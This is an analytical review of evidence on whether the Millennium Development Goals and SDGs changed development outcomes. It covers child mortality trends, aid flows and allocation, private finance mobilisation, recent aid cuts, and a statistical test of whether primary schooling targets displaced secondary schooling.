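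In the average low-income country, the child death rate fell by 2.0% a year in the 1990s and by 4.3% a year from 2000 to 2015. In the average sub-Saharan African country, the rate of decline increased from 1.2% to 4.0% a year. The pace of decline hardly changed in middle-income countries and slowed in Latin America and the Caribbean. Despite the faster decline in Africa, only 12 of 48 African countries met the target of cutting child deaths by two thirds.

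Clemens and colleagues were therefore right that most African countries would miss the target. But history was a poorer guide to progress in African schooling than their curves implied, as they had warned it could be. In the average African country with data, the share of children completing primary school rose by 0.3 percentage points a year before 2000 and by 1.6 points a year afterwards.

Environmental results were mostly poor. Only 37 of 150 countries did even slightly better on forest cover than before the goals were adopted, and developing countries lost more than 700,000 square kilometres of forest between 2000 and 2015.

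Brookings' *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era*, in which McArthur and Rasmussen summarise their article, attributes 9.7 to 18.7 million of the lives saved to fewer child deaths, 7.7 million to progress on HIV/AIDS, 3.2 million to tuberculosis and 0.4 to 0.7 million to safer childbirth. The figures for children and mothers come from comparisons with the trend of the 1990s, but the data from before 2000 were too poor to do the same for HIV/AIDS and tuberculosis. In the working paper, the HIV figure is an estimate of all the deaths that drug treatment averted, and the tuberculosis figure assumes that deaths would otherwise have stayed at their 2001 level. If the published article uses the same methods, about 11 million of the lives saved, or between a third and a half of the total, don't come from a comparison with an earlier trend.

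### Why the studies seem to disagree

Friedman found that child deaths began to fall faster before the MDGs, and McArthur and Rasmussen found that they fell faster under the MDGs. Both can be true. If child deaths in a country fell by 2% a year until 1998 and by 4% a year from then on, Friedman's method would date the change to 1998, so it would not count as an effect of the MDGs. McArthur and Rasmussen's method would compare the 4% after 2000 with the 1990s average of 2.4%, so it would count lives saved after 2000 even though the rate of decline did not change that year.

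McArthur and Rasmussen object that the date of a change doesn't show its size. In their example, progress begins to recover from a slump in 1995 and settles ten years later at twice its old rate. Friedman's method would date the change to 1995 and miss the new rate, which matters more. They are right that the date alone is not enough, but whatever started the recovery in 1995 might also have produced the higher rate.

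The estimated gain depends heavily on which earlier years a researcher uses as the baseline. Suppose a country has a child death rate of 100 in 2000, and the rate falls by 4% a year to 54 in 2015. If the rate had been falling by 2% a year before 2000, the old trend would have taken it to 74 by 2015, so the gain is 20. If it had been falling by 3% a year, the old trend would have taken it to 63, so the gain is only 9. A one-point difference in the earlier rate of decline cuts the gain by more than half, even though the country's record after 2000 is the same.

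McArthur and Rasmussen's estimate is a range mainly because it depends on the baseline period. Child deaths fell unusually slowly in the early 1990s. Faster progress saved up to 18.7 million children when measured against 1990 to 2000, but 9.7 million when measured against 1996 to 2001, when deaths were already falling faster. The lower estimate seems fairer because the later baseline avoids attributing the recovery from a slow start to the 1990s to the MDG era.

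A country's progress can speed up in proportional terms but slow down in absolute terms. For example, if a death rate of about 136 in 1990 fell by 3% a year until 2000 and by 4% a year afterwards, the proportional decline sped up, but the absolute decline slowed from 3.6 points a year to 3.1. Fukuda-Parr and Greenstein used absolute changes, which helps to explain why they found so few countries speeding up on child deaths. Friedman used proportional changes, and so did McArthur and Rasmussen for deaths. Proportional rates make more sense for deaths because equal absolute cuts get harder as the rate falls. Basic vaccines may bring the rate down from 200 to 160, while a cut from 10 to 8 probably requires sophisticated care for newborns.

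Whether progress sped up after the goals were adopted can depend on whether countries are weighted equally or by population. Weighting by population makes India's results count far more than Malawi's. In the average developing country, the annual fall in undernourishment increased from 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points after 2000. But undernourishment fell more slowly than before in China, India and several other populous countries, so by 2015 there were 100 to 169 million more undernourished people than there would have been on the earlier trend.

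The studies also measured different things. Friedman tracked the share of people living with HIV, which can stay high because treatment keeps infected people alive. McArthur and Rasmussen looked at deaths from AIDS, which in Africa peaked at 1.6 million in 2005 and had halved by 2015. Friedman had too little data to test maternal deaths, undernourishment or primary school completion, and some of the clearest accelerations were in school completion. Data revisions also affected the results. In 2010 the UN put the 2009 child death rate in developing countries at 66 per 1,000 births. By 2015 it had lowered that estimate to 58, so researchers using the earlier figures saw less progress than there had been.

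### How far the 1990s trend can stretch

Cha (2017), in *The impact of the worldwide Millennium Development Goals campaign*, makes a bolder claim from similar evidence. Cha projected each country's 1990s trend forward and treated the difference between the projection and the outcome as the effect of the MDG campaign. The analysis covers maternal deaths up to 2010 and deaths of children under five up to 2011.

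Egypt and Senegal show why it is useful to compare a country's progress with its earlier trend. In Egypt the child death rate fell from 86 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 44 in 2000 and 21 in 2011. This was almost exactly the rate expected if the 1990s trend had continued, although other researchers held Egypt up as a success. In Senegal the rate barely moved in the 1990s, from 136 to 130, and then halved to 65 by 2011, when it would have been 124 had the earlier trend continued. Senegal therefore looks like a much more interesting case for studying what changed after 2000.

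In Cha's results, countries in sub-Saharan Africa were on average 4.3 years ahead of their earlier trend toward the target for mothers and 4.4 years ahead for children. Other regions gained less, and some gained nothing.

However, these effects are not statistically significant. The estimate for mothers in sub-Saharan Africa is 131 fewer deaths per 100,000 births, with an uncertainty range from 300 fewer deaths to 38 more. The range for children also includes zero. Cha thinks a larger sample or more recent data might have given a clearer result, which is possible, but the study doesn't establish an effect.

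Some of the projections are also hard to believe. In Botswana, maternal deaths rose from 140 per 100,000 births in 1990 to 350 in 2000. Extending that rise gives 867 for 2010. The actual figure was 160, and Cha credits the MDG campaign with the whole difference. But the earlier rise happened during the AIDS epidemic, and there was little reason to expect it to continue at the same rate for another decade. This method makes later progress look larger in countries where the 1990s were worse.

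The more basic problem is that the difference between a projection and an outcome includes the effects of everything that changed after 2000, such as new drugs, the end of a war, higher export prices and the MDGs. Cha concludes that the campaign accounts for 97% of the fall in maternal deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, but the calculation can show only that very little of the fall would have happened if the trends of the 1990s had continued.

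### Economic growth and other explanations

Economic growth is the most obvious alternative to the MDGs as an explanation for faster progress after 2000. Many developing countries grew much faster in the 2000s than in the 1990s, and richer families can afford better food, cleaner homes and medical care. French (2016), in *Did the Millennium Development Goals Change Trends in Child Mortality?*, accepts that child deaths fell faster after 2000 but attributes this to a "coincidental burst of economic growth" rather than to more healthcare or public health programmes.

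According to French's own summary of the article, economic growth was the most significant factor in the yearly falls in child deaths. The link between income and child deaths held up in several versions of the analysis, including ones that allowed for healthier populations growing richer. The timing also fits, since both growth in developing countries and progress on child deaths sped up and then slowed towards the end of the decade.

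Friedman's dates fit this explanation reasonably well. Output per worker picked up in 1996, and child deaths began to fall faster one to four years later. The goals are unlikely to have caused the growth because, as Friedman points out, aid is a very small part of the world economy.

Economic growth may not explain all of the faster progress. McArthur and Rasmussen ask why the same growth would have come with much faster progress on child deaths and schooling but not on water or sanitation. Clemens and colleagues cite research finding that richer countries had better health and schooling, but that a country's progress on these did not follow its rate of growth. *Childhood Mortality and Economic Growth*, a study of three decades of falling child deaths, found that growth reduces the risk of death but that countries could not rely on growth alone to reach the MDG target. This doesn't contradict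 French, since growth could explain most of the speed-up and still not be enough to cut child deaths by two thirds.

HIV treatment is the hardest case for the view that economic growth explains the progress, because rising incomes among patients can't account for how far treatment expanded. In 2000 only seven developing countries had more than 5% of their infected people on treatment. By 2015 well over 15 million people in developing countries were receiving it. McArthur and Rasmussen attribute much of this increase to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which paid its first grants in 2003, and to an American programme that began the same year.

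Progress against HIV after the MDGs were adopted doesn't show that the goals caused it. The original MDG on HIV was about stopping the spread of the virus and did not mention treatment. Governments added a target for universal access to treatment in 2005, after the early success of the two programmes had raised their ambitions. The programmes seem to have influenced the goal at least as much as it influenced them. The MDGs may have helped to attract the growing health aid that paid for treatment, but a comparison of trends can't show whether they did.

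The evidence that the MDGs sped up progress is somewhat stronger for malaria. In 2005 the UN Millennium Project recommended distributing insecticide-treated bed nets on a mass scale, and the United States launched a large malaria programme soon afterwards. Malaria deaths fell by 2.7% a year from 2000 to 2005 and by 5.6% a year from 2005 to 2013. Had the earlier trend continued, about 180,000 more people would have died of malaria in 2013. The link from the goals to the recommendation, and then to bed nets and fewer deaths, is at least specific enough to investigate. But McArthur managed the UN Millennium Project, and he and Rasmussen chose 2005 as the turning point partly because of its recommendation. The estimates of malaria deaths are also uncertain, and hardly any country has good figures from before 2000.

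French's explanation is strongest for developing countries as a whole, where growth was widespread and the change in the pace of progress was fairly modest. It is weaker for diseases where new drugs or bed nets made an obvious difference. Neither pattern is much evidence of the MDGs' effect, because governments and donors might have bought the drugs and nets without the goals.

### The SDGs so far

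Most available figures for the SDGs are still about targets. In 2026 the UN announced that a little over a third of the targets were on track or making significant progress. Lafortune and Sachs's network, the Sustainable Development Solutions Network, reported in June 2026 that only 16% were on track.

The two figures differ mostly because the UN's share includes targets that are making significant progress as well as those that are on track, while the network's share includes only those on track. A target can be making significant progress and still be likely to be missed in 2030. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to how many targets the world is likely to meet, while the higher one is more useful for seeing where things are improving at a reasonable speed. Some of the gap may also come from differences in the underlying statistics.

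Neither share is a good measure of whether the SDGs work, because several SDG targets call for ending a problem, such as hunger, where the MDGs called for reducing it. The same progress will therefore look worse under the SDGs than it did under the MDGs. Clemens and colleagues' complaint about manufactured failure applies at least as strongly here.

The years before 2015 are a poor baseline for judging how the SDGs affected the pace of progress, because governments were pursuing the MDGs then. If progress continued at the same pace after 2015, the SDGs might have had no effect, or they might have done as much good as the MDGs.

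In 2020, four years after the SDGs took effect, the COVID-19 pandemic closed schools, disrupted health services and pushed many families back into poverty. In a simple comparison of the years before and after 2015, these setbacks would count as effects of the SDGs. Stopping the comparison in 2019 avoids the problem but leaves only four years, which is very little time for a government to change a policy and for the results to appear in the statistics.

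Every UN member state adopted the SDGs, so researchers have no countries that stayed out to use as a comparison. Rich countries could serve as a rough comparison under the MDGs, but the SDGs apply to them too. Comparing countries hit hard by the pandemic with countries hit lightly would measure the effect of the pandemic, because both groups had the same goals. The American rejection of the SDGs in 2025 doesn't help much, because it involves a single, very unusual country whose government changed many other policies at the same time.

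## Evidence from aid flows and public budgets

If global goals influence governments, some of that influence should appear in their spending, which is harder to fake than a speech or a plan. Spending data show when donors gave more and which countries and sectors received the money. They don't show why donors gave more, so it is hard to tell whether a goal changed spending or whether the political mood led to both the goal and the spending.

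### Aid under the MDGs

The evidence on total aid is fairly favourable to the MDGs. *More Money or More Development* (Kenny and Sumner, 2011) reports that official development assistance stagnated in the 1990s, then grew from $72 billion in 2000 to $128 billion in 2009. The increase was close to the roughly $50 billion that studies had estimated the goals would cost. But rich countries' economies also grew, and aid was no higher as a share of their GDP in 2009 than in 1991, so the rise was partly a recovery from the cuts of the 1990s.

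More of the aid also went to poor countries and social services, as the goals implied it should. Aid per person in low-income countries rose from $27 to $47 between 2000 and 2009, after falling steeply in the previous decade. This increase is probably overstated, because some large countries that received little aid per person had left the low-income group by 2009. Aid to sub-Saharan Africa rose from $12 billion to $42 billion over the same period. Donor governments doubled direct spending on social services such as health and education between 2000 and 2008, while their spending on the productive parts of the economy stagnated.

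Donors already had nearly the same goals, which the OECD published in 1996. If aid agencies were simply following those, the shift towards social services might have started then. Kenny and Sumner find that it started in about 2001, and take this as some evidence that the MDGs themselves played a role. The evidence is not very strong, because aid agencies plan years ahead and the shift could have been a slow response to the 1996 goals.

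Kenny and Sumner also found that countries with small populations received more aid relative to their GDP than large ones, and that this pattern was about twice as strong in 2009 as in 1995. Donors would behave this way if they wanted as many countries as possible to meet the targets, since a small country is cheaper to bring up to the target and counts as much as a large one. But the calculation accounts only for population and income, and it doesn't show whether the pattern strengthened before or after 2000.

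Donors' stated priorities match the MDGs less closely. Kenny and Sumner cite Fukuda-Parr's review of the aid policies of 20 governments and the EU between 2003 and 2007. Education was a core priority for 15 of the 21 donors and income poverty for 13. Human rights, which were not among the MDGs, were a core priority for 17, and governance for 15. Few donors put much emphasis on maternal or child mortality, although each of these had its own MDG.

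An index of how much rich countries' policies help poor countries rose somewhat between 2003 and 2010, even with aid excluded, and especially on trade. The comparison uses only two years, neither from before the MDGs, so it provides little evidence of what caused the rise.

Donors had chosen concrete goals partly to appeal to voters, but in the World Values Survey only 5% of Americans and a quarter of Norwegians had heard of the MDGs. If the goals raised aid budgets, they more likely did so by influencing ministers, officials and campaigners than by influencing the public.

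### The growth of health aid

The case that the MDGs influenced funding is most promising in health, the subject of three of the eight goals. *Seven Million Lives Saved* cites estimates that health aid, adjusted for inflation, nearly tripled from $10.9 billion in 2000 to more than $30 billion a year from 2011 to 2013.

The money helped launch or expand several new organisations: the Global Fund, the American government's AIDS and malaria programmes, and Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries. Health aid grew through these organisations, but that doesn't explain why donors funded them. The AIDS epidemic was an obvious reason to give, with or without a goal. The American AIDS programme is especially weak evidence for the MDGs' influence, because the administration that created it had, in Kenny and Sumner's words, "no love for the MDGs". The malaria programme is stronger evidence, because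 it followed the UN Millennium Project's advice on bed nets.

Debt relief, whose main programme began before the MDGs, is a different kind of rival explanation. It left poor governments with money they would otherwise have paid to creditors, so it may have raised their own health budgets more than it raised health aid. It also counts as ODA, so total aid can rise when a donor cancels an old debt and sends no new money.

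The later links in the chain, from money to results, are easier to establish. Vaccination rates in low-income countries stagnated in the 1990s and rose clearly in the 2000s, when Gavi was paying for vaccines on a large scale. Kenny and Sumner consider this one of the stronger cases of aid leading to better results. The share of births attended by skilled staff in these countries rose by only about six percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Neither trend shows whether the goals affected funding.

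### Which countries donors chose

A donor can spend more on aid without spending it where the problems are. In *Aid distribution and the MDGs*, Baulch (2004) used data from 2000 to 2002 to compare where the largest donors sent their aid with where the world's poor people lived. He ranked 73 developing countries from poorest to richest by income per person. At each point in the ranking, he compared the share of the world's poor people living in the countries up to that point with the share of a donor's aid that those countries received. If the two shares are equal at every point, the donor gives to each country in exact proportion to its number of poor people.

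The Suits index summarises the result. It is 0 for a donor that gives in proportion, −1 for one that gives everything to the poorest country, and +1 for one that gives everything to the richest country on the list. Baulch repeated the analysis for underweight children, children out of school and deaths of children under five.

| Donor | Aid per year, 2000–02 | Index for extreme poverty | Index for child deaths |
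|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $10.2 billion | +0.36 | +0.46 |
| European Commission | $8.2 billion | +0.30 | +0.39 |
| Japan | $8.1 billion | +0.22 | +0.37 |
| World Bank (grants and cheap loans) | $5.1 billion | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| France | $3.3 billion | +0.18 | +0.29 |
| Germany | $3.2 billion | +0.15 | +0.28 |
| United Nations | $3.1 billion | −0.01 | +0.13 |
| United Kingdom | $3.0 billion | −0.31 | −0.14 |
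| Netherlands | $2.4 billion | −0.16 | 0.00 |

The two largest donors favoured better-off countries the most. The United States gave large sums to Jordan, Egypt, Russia and Colombia, and the European Commission to middle-income countries in Eastern Europe and North Africa. India had about 43% of the underweight children in the 73 countries but received only 3.6% of the aid that donor governments gave directly. France collected more from India in debt repayments than it gave it in aid.

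Donors rank in nearly the same order whichever measure of deprivation is used. Baulch concludes that, whatever they said in public, donors did not seem to use different measures of deprivation to allocate aid. Diplomatic interests and colonial ties probably explain more of the pattern of aid.

These figures describe donors' habits when the MDGs were new, so they can't show that the goals failed to change those habits. The later growth of aid to low-income countries suggests that some did change. Whether aid should be proportional to the number of poor people is also debatable, because India could pay for more of its own clinics than Niger could. Baulch agrees that aid should go where governments can use it well.

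Donors could reasonably use the MDGs to justify conflicting ways of dividing aid among countries. A donor who wanted the world to meet its child mortality target would have concentrated on India and Nigeria, which accounted for 39% of child deaths in the 73 countries Baulch studied, while one who wanted to raise the number of countries on track would have preferred small countries.

### National budgets

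Poor countries' own budgets matter more than aid in most cases. Kenny and Sumner calculate that low-income countries spent about 8% of their GDP on health and education, or $41 per person, while aid for the two sectors came to around $7.50 per person. They found no clear trend in the countries' own spending as a share of GDP after the MDGs were adopted. Spending per person rose, but mainly because the economies grew.

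Governments were more willing to change their plans. A UN Development Programme survey of 30 countries found that 25 had adapted the MDGs or their indicators to national circumstances. The survey covered only countries that already had some official process for the MDGs, so it is a little surprising that five had not adapted them. The World Bank's scores for the quality of policy in low-income countries barely changed between 2005 and 2009. No region improved by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 6, but these figures would not show any improvement before 2005.

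The goals may have influenced budgets even where spending on education or health stayed flat as a share of GDP. A ministry could have moved money from universities to primary schools, or from city hospitals to rural clinics, without changing its total spending. Researchers need budgets broken down by programme to find such shifts.

Some finance ministries have tried SDG budgeting, in which officials label each item of public spending with the goals it serves. The labels can, for instance, show members of parliament that a goal the government praises gets almost no money. But a road that was already in the budget can be labeled as spending on SDG 9, the goal on industry and infrastructure, without any change in the amount spent. A labeled budget is evidence of reallocation only if the amounts differ from what the ministry was already planning to spend. Scholars who have reviewed the research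 on the SDGs report that reallocation is rare.

### From billions to trillions

The SDGs cover so much more than the MDGs that aid alone was not expected to pay for them. In April 2015, six development banks and the International Monetary Fund presented a plan to finance the goals in the Development Committee's *From Billions to Trillions*. The plan started from about $135 billion a year in ODA, and remittances, philanthropy, foreign investment and other flows brought the total to nearly $1 trillion. The rest would have to come from poor countries' own taxes and, above all, from private investors.

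Aid was supposed to draw in private money. A pension fund, for example, might want to invest in a power station in Kenya but fear losing its money. A development bank can lend alongside the fund, or guarantee part of the fund's loan and bear some of the loss if the borrower defaults. If this persuades the fund to invest, a small amount of public money has mobilised a larger amount of private money. The World Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, promised to "mobilize trillions of dollars" in this way (World Bank, 2015).

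The plan acknowledged the main difficulty, which was that private money follows risk and reward, and that the available funds were not "programmable by—or responsive to—policy making bodies or conferences". A UN goal does not by itself make a power station more profitable.

Official development finance has mobilised much less private money than the slogan promised. According to the OECD's *Trends in private finance mobilisation* (2026), it mobilised a record $77 billion in 2024 and a little over $600 billion from 2012 to 2024. The yearly gap between what the SDGs would cost and the money available grew from $2.5 trillion in 2015 to $4.0 trillion in 2022. The private money mobilised in 2024 would cover about 2% of the 2022 gap. Private finance mobilised this way was already growing before governments adopted the SDGs.

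Even the $77 billion may overstate what public money achieved, because the OECD's method assumes rather than tests that investors would have stayed away without official support. Some of them might have invested anyway and received the protection for free.

Only 8% of the private finance mobilised from 2021 to 2024 went to the least developed countries, a UN category of especially poor states. Brazil and India together received about a quarter of the finance that donors could assign to a specific country. Banking and business services received 42%. Private finance favours some SDGs over others because investors can earn a steady return more easily from a bank or a power company than from a village school.

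Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, called the model a "fantasy", according to *From billions to nowhere* (2025) by the Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns for changes at the Bank. Kenny (2025), in *The Crisis of Climate and Development Finance*, judges that attempts to unlock trillions project by project have "comprehensively failed". The Center for Global Development, the think tank that published Kenny's speech, has proposed reversing the approach, so that private lending supports public projects and donors save scarce grants for basic services in the poorest countries. Judged against the trillions promised, the model clearly failed, though some individual investments may well have been worthwhile.

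### The fall in aid since 2024

Aid grew for part of the SDG period, but this growth is little evidence that the goals influenced how much donors spent or where. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts the increase at 33% between 2019 and 2023, after inflation, and attributes it to the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. ODA also includes money that donors spend on refugees at home, which came to $23 billion in 2025. In the same year, Ukraine received $44.9 billion from donor governments and EU institutions, compared with $28.1 billion for all of the least developed countries.

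Aid fell by 6% in 2024 and by 23% in 2025, to $174.3 billion. The 2025 fall was the largest on record and returned aid to its 2015 level. The United States cut its aid by 57% and accounted for three quarters of the total decline. Germany cut its aid by 17%, France and the United Kingdom by 11% each, and Japan by 6%.

The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026), published in June, projects a further 6.9% fall in aid in 2026, to the lowest level since 2014. It also projects that donor governments' direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa will fall to its lowest level since the early 2000s, which would undo the growth of the MDG years. Health aid could fall by 29% to 46% between 2024 and 2026, and aid for malaria control by as much as 60%. In Malawi, where foreign money pays for about 60% of health spending, direct health aid could halve.

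The OECD projected health aid by assuming that each donor would divide its total among sectors as it had in 2024. The projected cuts to health are large because the donors reducing aid the most had spent a lot on health, so the projections don't show that donors have turned against health in particular. Data on how donors actually divided their aid will better show which sectors they chose to protect.

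Donors' priorities changed during this period, while the SDGs stayed the same. The OECD lists strained public finances, geopolitical tension and pressure to spend more on defence among the reasons for the cuts. The deepest American cuts came in the year the United States rejected the goals, probably because a new government disliked both aid and the goals, though one could argue that the goals had been holding aid up. Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Japan cut aid without renouncing the goals, so endorsing the SDGs evidently did little to protect aid budgets once governments wanted the money for other things. Goals may still help to direct money when donors are already willing to give, as the MDG figures roughly suggest.

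The UN also has a non-binding target for each donor to give 0.7% of its national income as aid. According to the OECD, only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded it in 2025, and the 34 donors together gave 0.26%.

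## Statistical tests of whether measured targets displace unmeasured ones

A government that expands primary schooling to meet a target may take money, teachers and officials' time from secondary schools. The second MDG will then look like a success on its own indicators while older pupils lose out. Bisbee and colleagues published a statistical test of this substitution effect in 2019 and found that primary enrolment grew relative to secondary enrolment after 2000, especially in countries with less accountable governments. Secondary enrolment did not fall, so the finding is less worrying than it sounds.

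### Rewarding one task out of several

The idea behind the test comes from the economics of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that appear in tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Both sides could be right, since a bonus affects both how hard people work and how they divide their effort.

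How much harm a bonus does depends on how the tasks interact. Suppose a little more effort on basic skills is worth B₁ to the employer, and a little more effort on everything else is worth B₂. If the employer can measure only basic skills, the best bonus for them rises with

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here C₁₂ is how much work on basic skills adds to the difficulty of doing a bit more of the other work, and C₂₂ is how quickly the other work gets harder as the teacher does more of it. The employer should offer a smaller bonus, or none, if the two compete for the same hours (C₁₂ is positive), and a larger bonus if work on one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative).

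The best contract is a flat wage in the extreme case where the unmeasured work is essential and the worker can move effort freely between tasks. This assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time. A builder in a hurry may neglect things the owner can't easily measure, such as attention to detail.

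Primary and secondary schools compete for teachers and money in any given year. Over a longer period they are complements, because secondary schools need pupils who have finished primary school. A target for primary schooling could therefore harm or help secondary schooling, and it takes data to find out which.

### A leader, her supporters and a target

Bisbee and colleagues apply this idea to governments by modelling a political leader who divides a budget B between primary schooling (p), secondary and higher education (h), and private favours (t for each supporter). To stay in power, she needs the backing of a share ω of the people who have a say in who rules. Her supporters stay loyal if her offer is at least as good as a rival's. She keeps whatever she doesn't spend, B − p − h − ωt, so she wants to satisfy them as cheaply as possible.

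A high ω represents an accountable government, whose leader needs many supporters. Giving favours to each of them is expensive, but a school can serve them all at once, so accountable leaders provide more schooling even without a global goal.

The MDGs enter the model as a reward β, which the leader receives only if primary schooling reaches a set level p̄. The reward could be aid, popularity at home or personal pride. Call the level she would have provided anyway p*, and the highest target she would find worth meeting p̂. The result then depends on how hard the target is:

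- If p̄ is no higher than p*, she has already met it and changes nothing.
- If p̄ lies between p* and p̂, she raises primary schooling to exactly p̄ and cuts secondary schooling.
- If p̄ is at or above p̂, she ignores it.

A simplified example without the favours and the rival shows why. Suppose a government must keep √p + √h at 4 to satisfy its supporters, and each unit of either kind of schooling costs 1. The cheapest way to do this is to provide 4 units of each, which costs 8. The government then learns it will receive a reward worth 1 if p reaches a target.

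| Target for p | Cheapest way to meet it | Total cost | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | p = 4, h = 4 | 8 | Nothing, because it already meets the target |
| 6.25 | p = 6.25, h = 2.25 | 8.5 | Meets the target, since the reward of 1 exceeds the extra cost of 0.5 |
| 9 | p = 9, h = 1 | 10 | Ignores the target, since the extra cost is 2 |

The highest target worth meeting is about 7.3, where the extra cost is exactly 1. In this example, the government cuts secondary schooling because supporters who get more primary schooling will accept less of something else, not because it has run out of money. The same happens in the full model, where the leader keeps what she saves.

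Changing what the supporters demand suggests how accountability matters. A more accountable government might have to keep √p + √h at 5. It would already provide 6.25 units of each, so a target of 6.25 would make no difference. A less accountable one might need to reach only 3, and would provide 2.25 units of each. Meeting the target of 6.25 would raise its costs from 4.5 to 6.5, which is more than a reward of 1 would cover, so it would not change what it provides either.

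This last case fits poorly with the prediction that the least accountable governments respond most. Bisbee and colleagues derive this prediction by assuming that every country can reach the target, because donors can offer more help where it is needed. That is a strong assumption for universal primary schooling, which Clemens and colleagues considered out of reach for much of Africa. On a strict reading of the model, the governments furthest behind should have ignored the goal. Yet McArthur and Rasmussen found that gains in school completion sped up mainly in low-income countries. If the MDG contributed to that, governments were probably responding to rewards for progress as well as for reaching the target.

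### Primary and secondary enrolment in 114 countries

To test the model, Bisbee and colleagues used UNESCO's enrolment rates for 1980 to 2010, combining secondary and higher education into one figure. They dropped countries with fewer than ten years of data and estimated the remaining missing values statistically. They write in their manuscript that this left 114 countries, but its main tables seem to cover about 165, because they contain 4,950 yearly observations, more than 114 countries could supply in 31 years.

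The first test concerns the yearly change in primary enrolment, ΔP. In simplified form the equation is

ΔP = a + γ₁M + γ₂(M × T) + γ₃(M × D) + controls

where M is 1 from 2000 onwards and 0 before, T is an index of how much economic data a government publishes, and D is 1 for a democracy. The controls include economic growth, aid and each country's own time trend. If the model is right, γ₁ should be positive, since primary enrolment should grow faster under the MDGs, while γ₂ and γ₃ should be negative, since accountable governments should respond less.

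Primary enrolment grew faster from 2000. With controls but without the two accountability terms, γ₁ is 0.073 and clearly distinguishable from zero. This coefficient is hard to interpret directly because Bisbee and colleagues stretched the enrolment scale near its top, where further gains are difficult. For a country at 80% of the maximum, it amounts to roughly one extra percentage point a year, which is a fairly large effect if it persists for a decade.

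Bisbee and colleagues then ran the same test on secondary and higher education. With the controls included, the coefficient is between 0.007 and 0.011, positive but too small to distinguish from zero. So growth in secondary enrolment didn't clearly change after 2000, let alone turn into a decline. Their estimates support only a decline relative to primary enrolment, although they write at one point that secondary enrolment declined.

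The evidence for substitution comes from the gap between the primary enrolment rate and the rate for secondary and higher education. In the simpler versions of the test, the gap after 2000 was 1.9 to 2.5 percentage points wider than the controls and each country's trend would predict. But the average gap shrank from 37 points before 2000 to 30 afterwards, as primary enrolment rose from 96% to 103% (rates can exceed 100% when children outside the official age group enrol) and secondary and higher enrolment rose from 59% to 72%. The gap widened only in the poorest countries, from 49 points to 52. The result for the full sample therefore depends heavily on whether the statistical trends correctly describe what would have happened without the MDGs.

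Another test assumes that the two enrolment rates are linked in the long run and checks whether that link changed in 2000. It also suggests that primary enrolment was higher after 2000 for a given level of secondary enrolment. The method can mislead if the rates aren't linked, and country-by-country checks found good evidence of a link in only about half of the sample. The results were similar when Bisbee and colleagues kept only the countries that clearly passed these checks.

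### Where governments responded less

The response was weaker where governments were more accountable, as the model predicts. In non-democracies, the estimated effect on primary enrolment was 0.084 at a transparency score of 0 and 0.038 at a score of 2, which is about the average after 2000. At a score of 0, the estimated effect on the gap between primary and secondary enrolment was 4.8 percentage points in non-democracies and 0.7 in democracies.

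However, different measures of accountability matter in different tests. When transparency and democracy are both included, only transparency clearly weakens the effect on primary enrolment, and only democracy clearly weakens the effect on the gap. In the long-run test, transparency again matters. Bisbee and colleagues interpret the transparency results as a sign that global indicators work mainly by giving people information, which they need less if their government already publishes plenty. This is plausible, but it would be more convincing if the results were more consistent across tests.

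Accountable governments tended to have high enrolment already, so a simpler explanation for their weaker response is that they had less room to improve. The model includes this as one reason for a weaker response, and the stretched scale and a control for past enrolment partly adjust for it. But a country could also have little room to improve because it is rich, whether or not its government is accountable.

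### No sign that aid explains the response

If governments expanded primary schools because donors paid them to, enrolment should have risen most where aid for primary schooling rose. Bisbee and colleagues found that this aid did increase after 2000, particularly in countries with low enrolment. But they estimated that a small fraction of the growth in enrolment came through the extra aid, and this fraction was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They cite Kijima and Lipscy, who similarly found that countries taking part in international tests of pupils received more education aid, but that this aid had no meaningful link to secondary enrolment.

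The sums may have been too small. Aid for primary schooling averaged 48 cents per person a year before 2000 and 79 cents afterwards, compared with about $50 for all aid. The method also requires strong assumptions, and it can't detect a government that built schools in the hope of aid that never arrived. Still, the result counts against the idea that the MDGs worked in education mainly by redirecting donors' money.

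### How much the school results can show

Bisbee and colleagues state that they make no causal claim. Their estimate of the MDGs' effect uses the same date for every country, so it can't separate the effect of the goals from that of other changes around 2000. The date is also slightly too early, because officials didn't settle the indicators until 2001.

Comparing two levels of schooling in the same country improves on the before-and-after studies of the MDGs. Faster growth or debt relief should help both primary and secondary schools, so a change in the balance between them points to a cause specific to primary schooling. But the MDG was not the only such cause, since the movement for basic education and the donors' own goals came before it. Clemens (2004) argues in *The Long Walk to School* that economic conditions and parents' education affect enrolment more than education policy does.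 Parents' education changes slowly, so the country trends may capture some of its effect, but the tests don't measure it directly.

Timing is another problem, because a child who started primary school in 2001 would reach secondary school around 2007, and the data end in 2010. Any large expansion of primary schooling will therefore widen the gap for several years, even if the government takes nothing away from secondary schools. To show displacement, researchers would need evidence that resources moved, such as changes in the number of teachers or the spending at each level. Bisbee and colleagues cite a study of American elementary schools by Fuller and Ladd that comes closer. When a federal law began to judge schools by results in the higher grades, schools moved their better teachers into those grades from the lower grades, which the law did not assess.

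The MDGs partly covered secondary schooling. The third goal called for as many girls as boys in secondary school, although a government could achieve that without raising total enrolment. This partial coverage would tend to make substitution away from secondary schools look smaller than substitution away from something the goals left out completely.

A more serious limitation is that a comparison with secondary enrolment would miss any displacement within primary schooling, where the push for enrolment may have lowered quality, as some critics feared. Researchers can test for displacement only where they have figures for what the target left out. Secondary enrolment is one of the better-measured parts of education, so the worst displacement may well have happened in parts that were not measured. *The Limits of Accounting-Based Accountability in Education (and Far Beyond)* argues that better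 counting will only rarely fix a school system's accountability problems, and that attempts to improve the data often weaken real accountability.

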